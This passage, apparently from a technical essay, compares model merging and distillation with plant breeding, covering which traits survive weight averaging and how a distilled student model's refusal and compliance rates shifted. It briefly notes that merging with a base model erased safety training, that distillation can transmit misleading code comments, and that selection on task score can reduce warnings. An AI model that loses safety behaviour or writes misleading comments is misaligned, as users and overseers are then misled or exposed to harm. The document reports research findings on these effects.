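Several methods from 2026 merge networks over repeated rounds, much as a breeding programme repeats crosses. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) pairs networks at random, and each merged child replaces an existing network if it scores higher. This is close to PBT with recombination, but without gradient training between rounds. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a generator to propose merging recipes and uses the best merged models as parents in the next round. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that such searches have to evaluate many candidates, which can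 take a lot of compute. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation can find competitive recipes with far fewer evaluations.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolved the tasks along with the models. They then measured how many questions at least one model in a group could answer, using benchmarks that played no part in selection. Groups of eight evolved models did 2.0% better on average than one ordinary model with eight attempts. Most of this gain came from one of the four model families, and the other three averaged only 0.4%. The program also had to discard merged models that wrote gibberish, much as some crosses between distant relatives produce offspring that can't survive.

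### Which traits survive a merge

Averaging tends to preserve traits that the parents share and erase those that only one of them has. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each copy also learned a different shortcut, such as relying on the order of two special markers inserted into the text. The average of all six models did slightly better than the individual models on ordinary reviews, but its accuracy on the shortcut tests was close to chance. When two models had one shortcut in common, that shortcut survived averaging with little loss.

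To see why, write each model's change from the common ancestor as s + u_i, where s is the part that all the models share and u_i is the part unique to model i. The average of M models differs from the ancestor by:

s + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)/M

Averaging keeps the shared change at full size but shrinks each unique change to a sixth when M is six. A shortcut that needs a larger change to work then disappears. This abrupt loss is an exception to the linear assumption above, so averaging can remove accidental traits. Zaman and colleagues also used averaging to reduce social biases by up to 68% without harming performance on the main task.

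The same process can erase desirable traits. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-trained models with its base model. As the base model's share increased, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the level of the base model, which had no safety training. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which both parents had, stayed nearly flat.

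In one experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and selected the results using only Japanese captions, yet the merged model still handled English captions. Japanese captions and their English translations produced similar images, with a similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.70 for the Japanese parent. This score measures consistency between the languages, not the quality of the English results. The shared-trait explanation fits this result too, because three of the four parents had trained mainly on English.

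### Beam learns from two experts

Reflection trained two specialised versions of its language model Beam, one on coding and reasoning and the other on safety and conversation. It then trained a third model, the student, to imitate both. This process, called distillation, combined the two experts without mixing their weights.

The student first trained on example answers for both experts' tasks, including some that the experts had written. It then wrote its own answers to new tasks. For each answer, the program picked one expert and compared the student's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) with the expert's. Training reduced the difference, measured by the KL divergence:

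D = Σ p_v ln(p_v/q_v)

p_v is the student's probability for token v, and q_v is the expert's. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the expert gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51.

Coding and mathematics tasks always went to the reasoning expert, safety and conversation tasks to the alignment expert, and instruction-following tasks to either with equal probability. The developers therefore decided which behaviours came from which parent, whereas a barley breeder has to wait for a useful combination to arise by chance. Because distillation compares outputs, the experts' hidden units don't need to match.

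The student kept most of both experts' abilities. It scored 96.9 on a mathematics competition, compared with 97.3 for the reasoning expert, and 79.3 on an instruction-following test, compared with 77.3 for the alignment expert. The score on one coding benchmark fell from 43.4 to 40.2, and on another it rose from 62.2 to 67.1. The student came much closer to perfect recombination than the merged mathematics and shopping model did, but it required a large training run.

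The student's safety behaviour changed during distillation, even though the alignment expert supervised every safety task. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%, in relative terms. This partly reversed the changes from the alignment expert's reinforcement learning. The student's training on other tasks may have affected the same weights.

Reflection also tested whether the style of the prompt determined which of the two experts the student behaved like. Reasoning did not deteriorate when difficult problems appeared in casual conversation. But models sometimes did not respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert.

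Distillation can still pass on accidental associations within a task. If the reasoning expert writes good code with misleading comments, the student learns both, because it imitates the whole answer. If no training task elicits a behaviour, the procedure does not determine which expert the student will resemble in that behaviour.

### How much recombination merging provides

Standard PBT has no recombination, but merging networks provides a partial form of it, as in the population where Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced weak models with mixtures of strong ones. Merging can separate two traits if the parents are related closely enough for their units to match, the parents differ in both traits, and the traits depend on different weights. The need for close relatives limits the method because they share defects. Late in a PBT run, when every network descends from one founder, both parents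 in any merge may have the founder's flaws, in which case the child usually will too.

A breeder can use c to calculate how quickly an association will fade. Networks have no equivalent of a genetic map, but an engineer could measure the effect by merging many random pairs and calculating the correlation between the traits among the offspring. In the example of forty networks, warnings had a correlation of −0.3 with the task score. If the correlation among merged offspring were still −0.3, selecting on the score would lower warnings as much as before, in standard deviations. If it were −0.1, the decline would be a third as large. The engineer would have to leave out offspring that write gibberish, because a broken network scores badly and gives few useful warnings, which would make the correlation look more favourable than it is.
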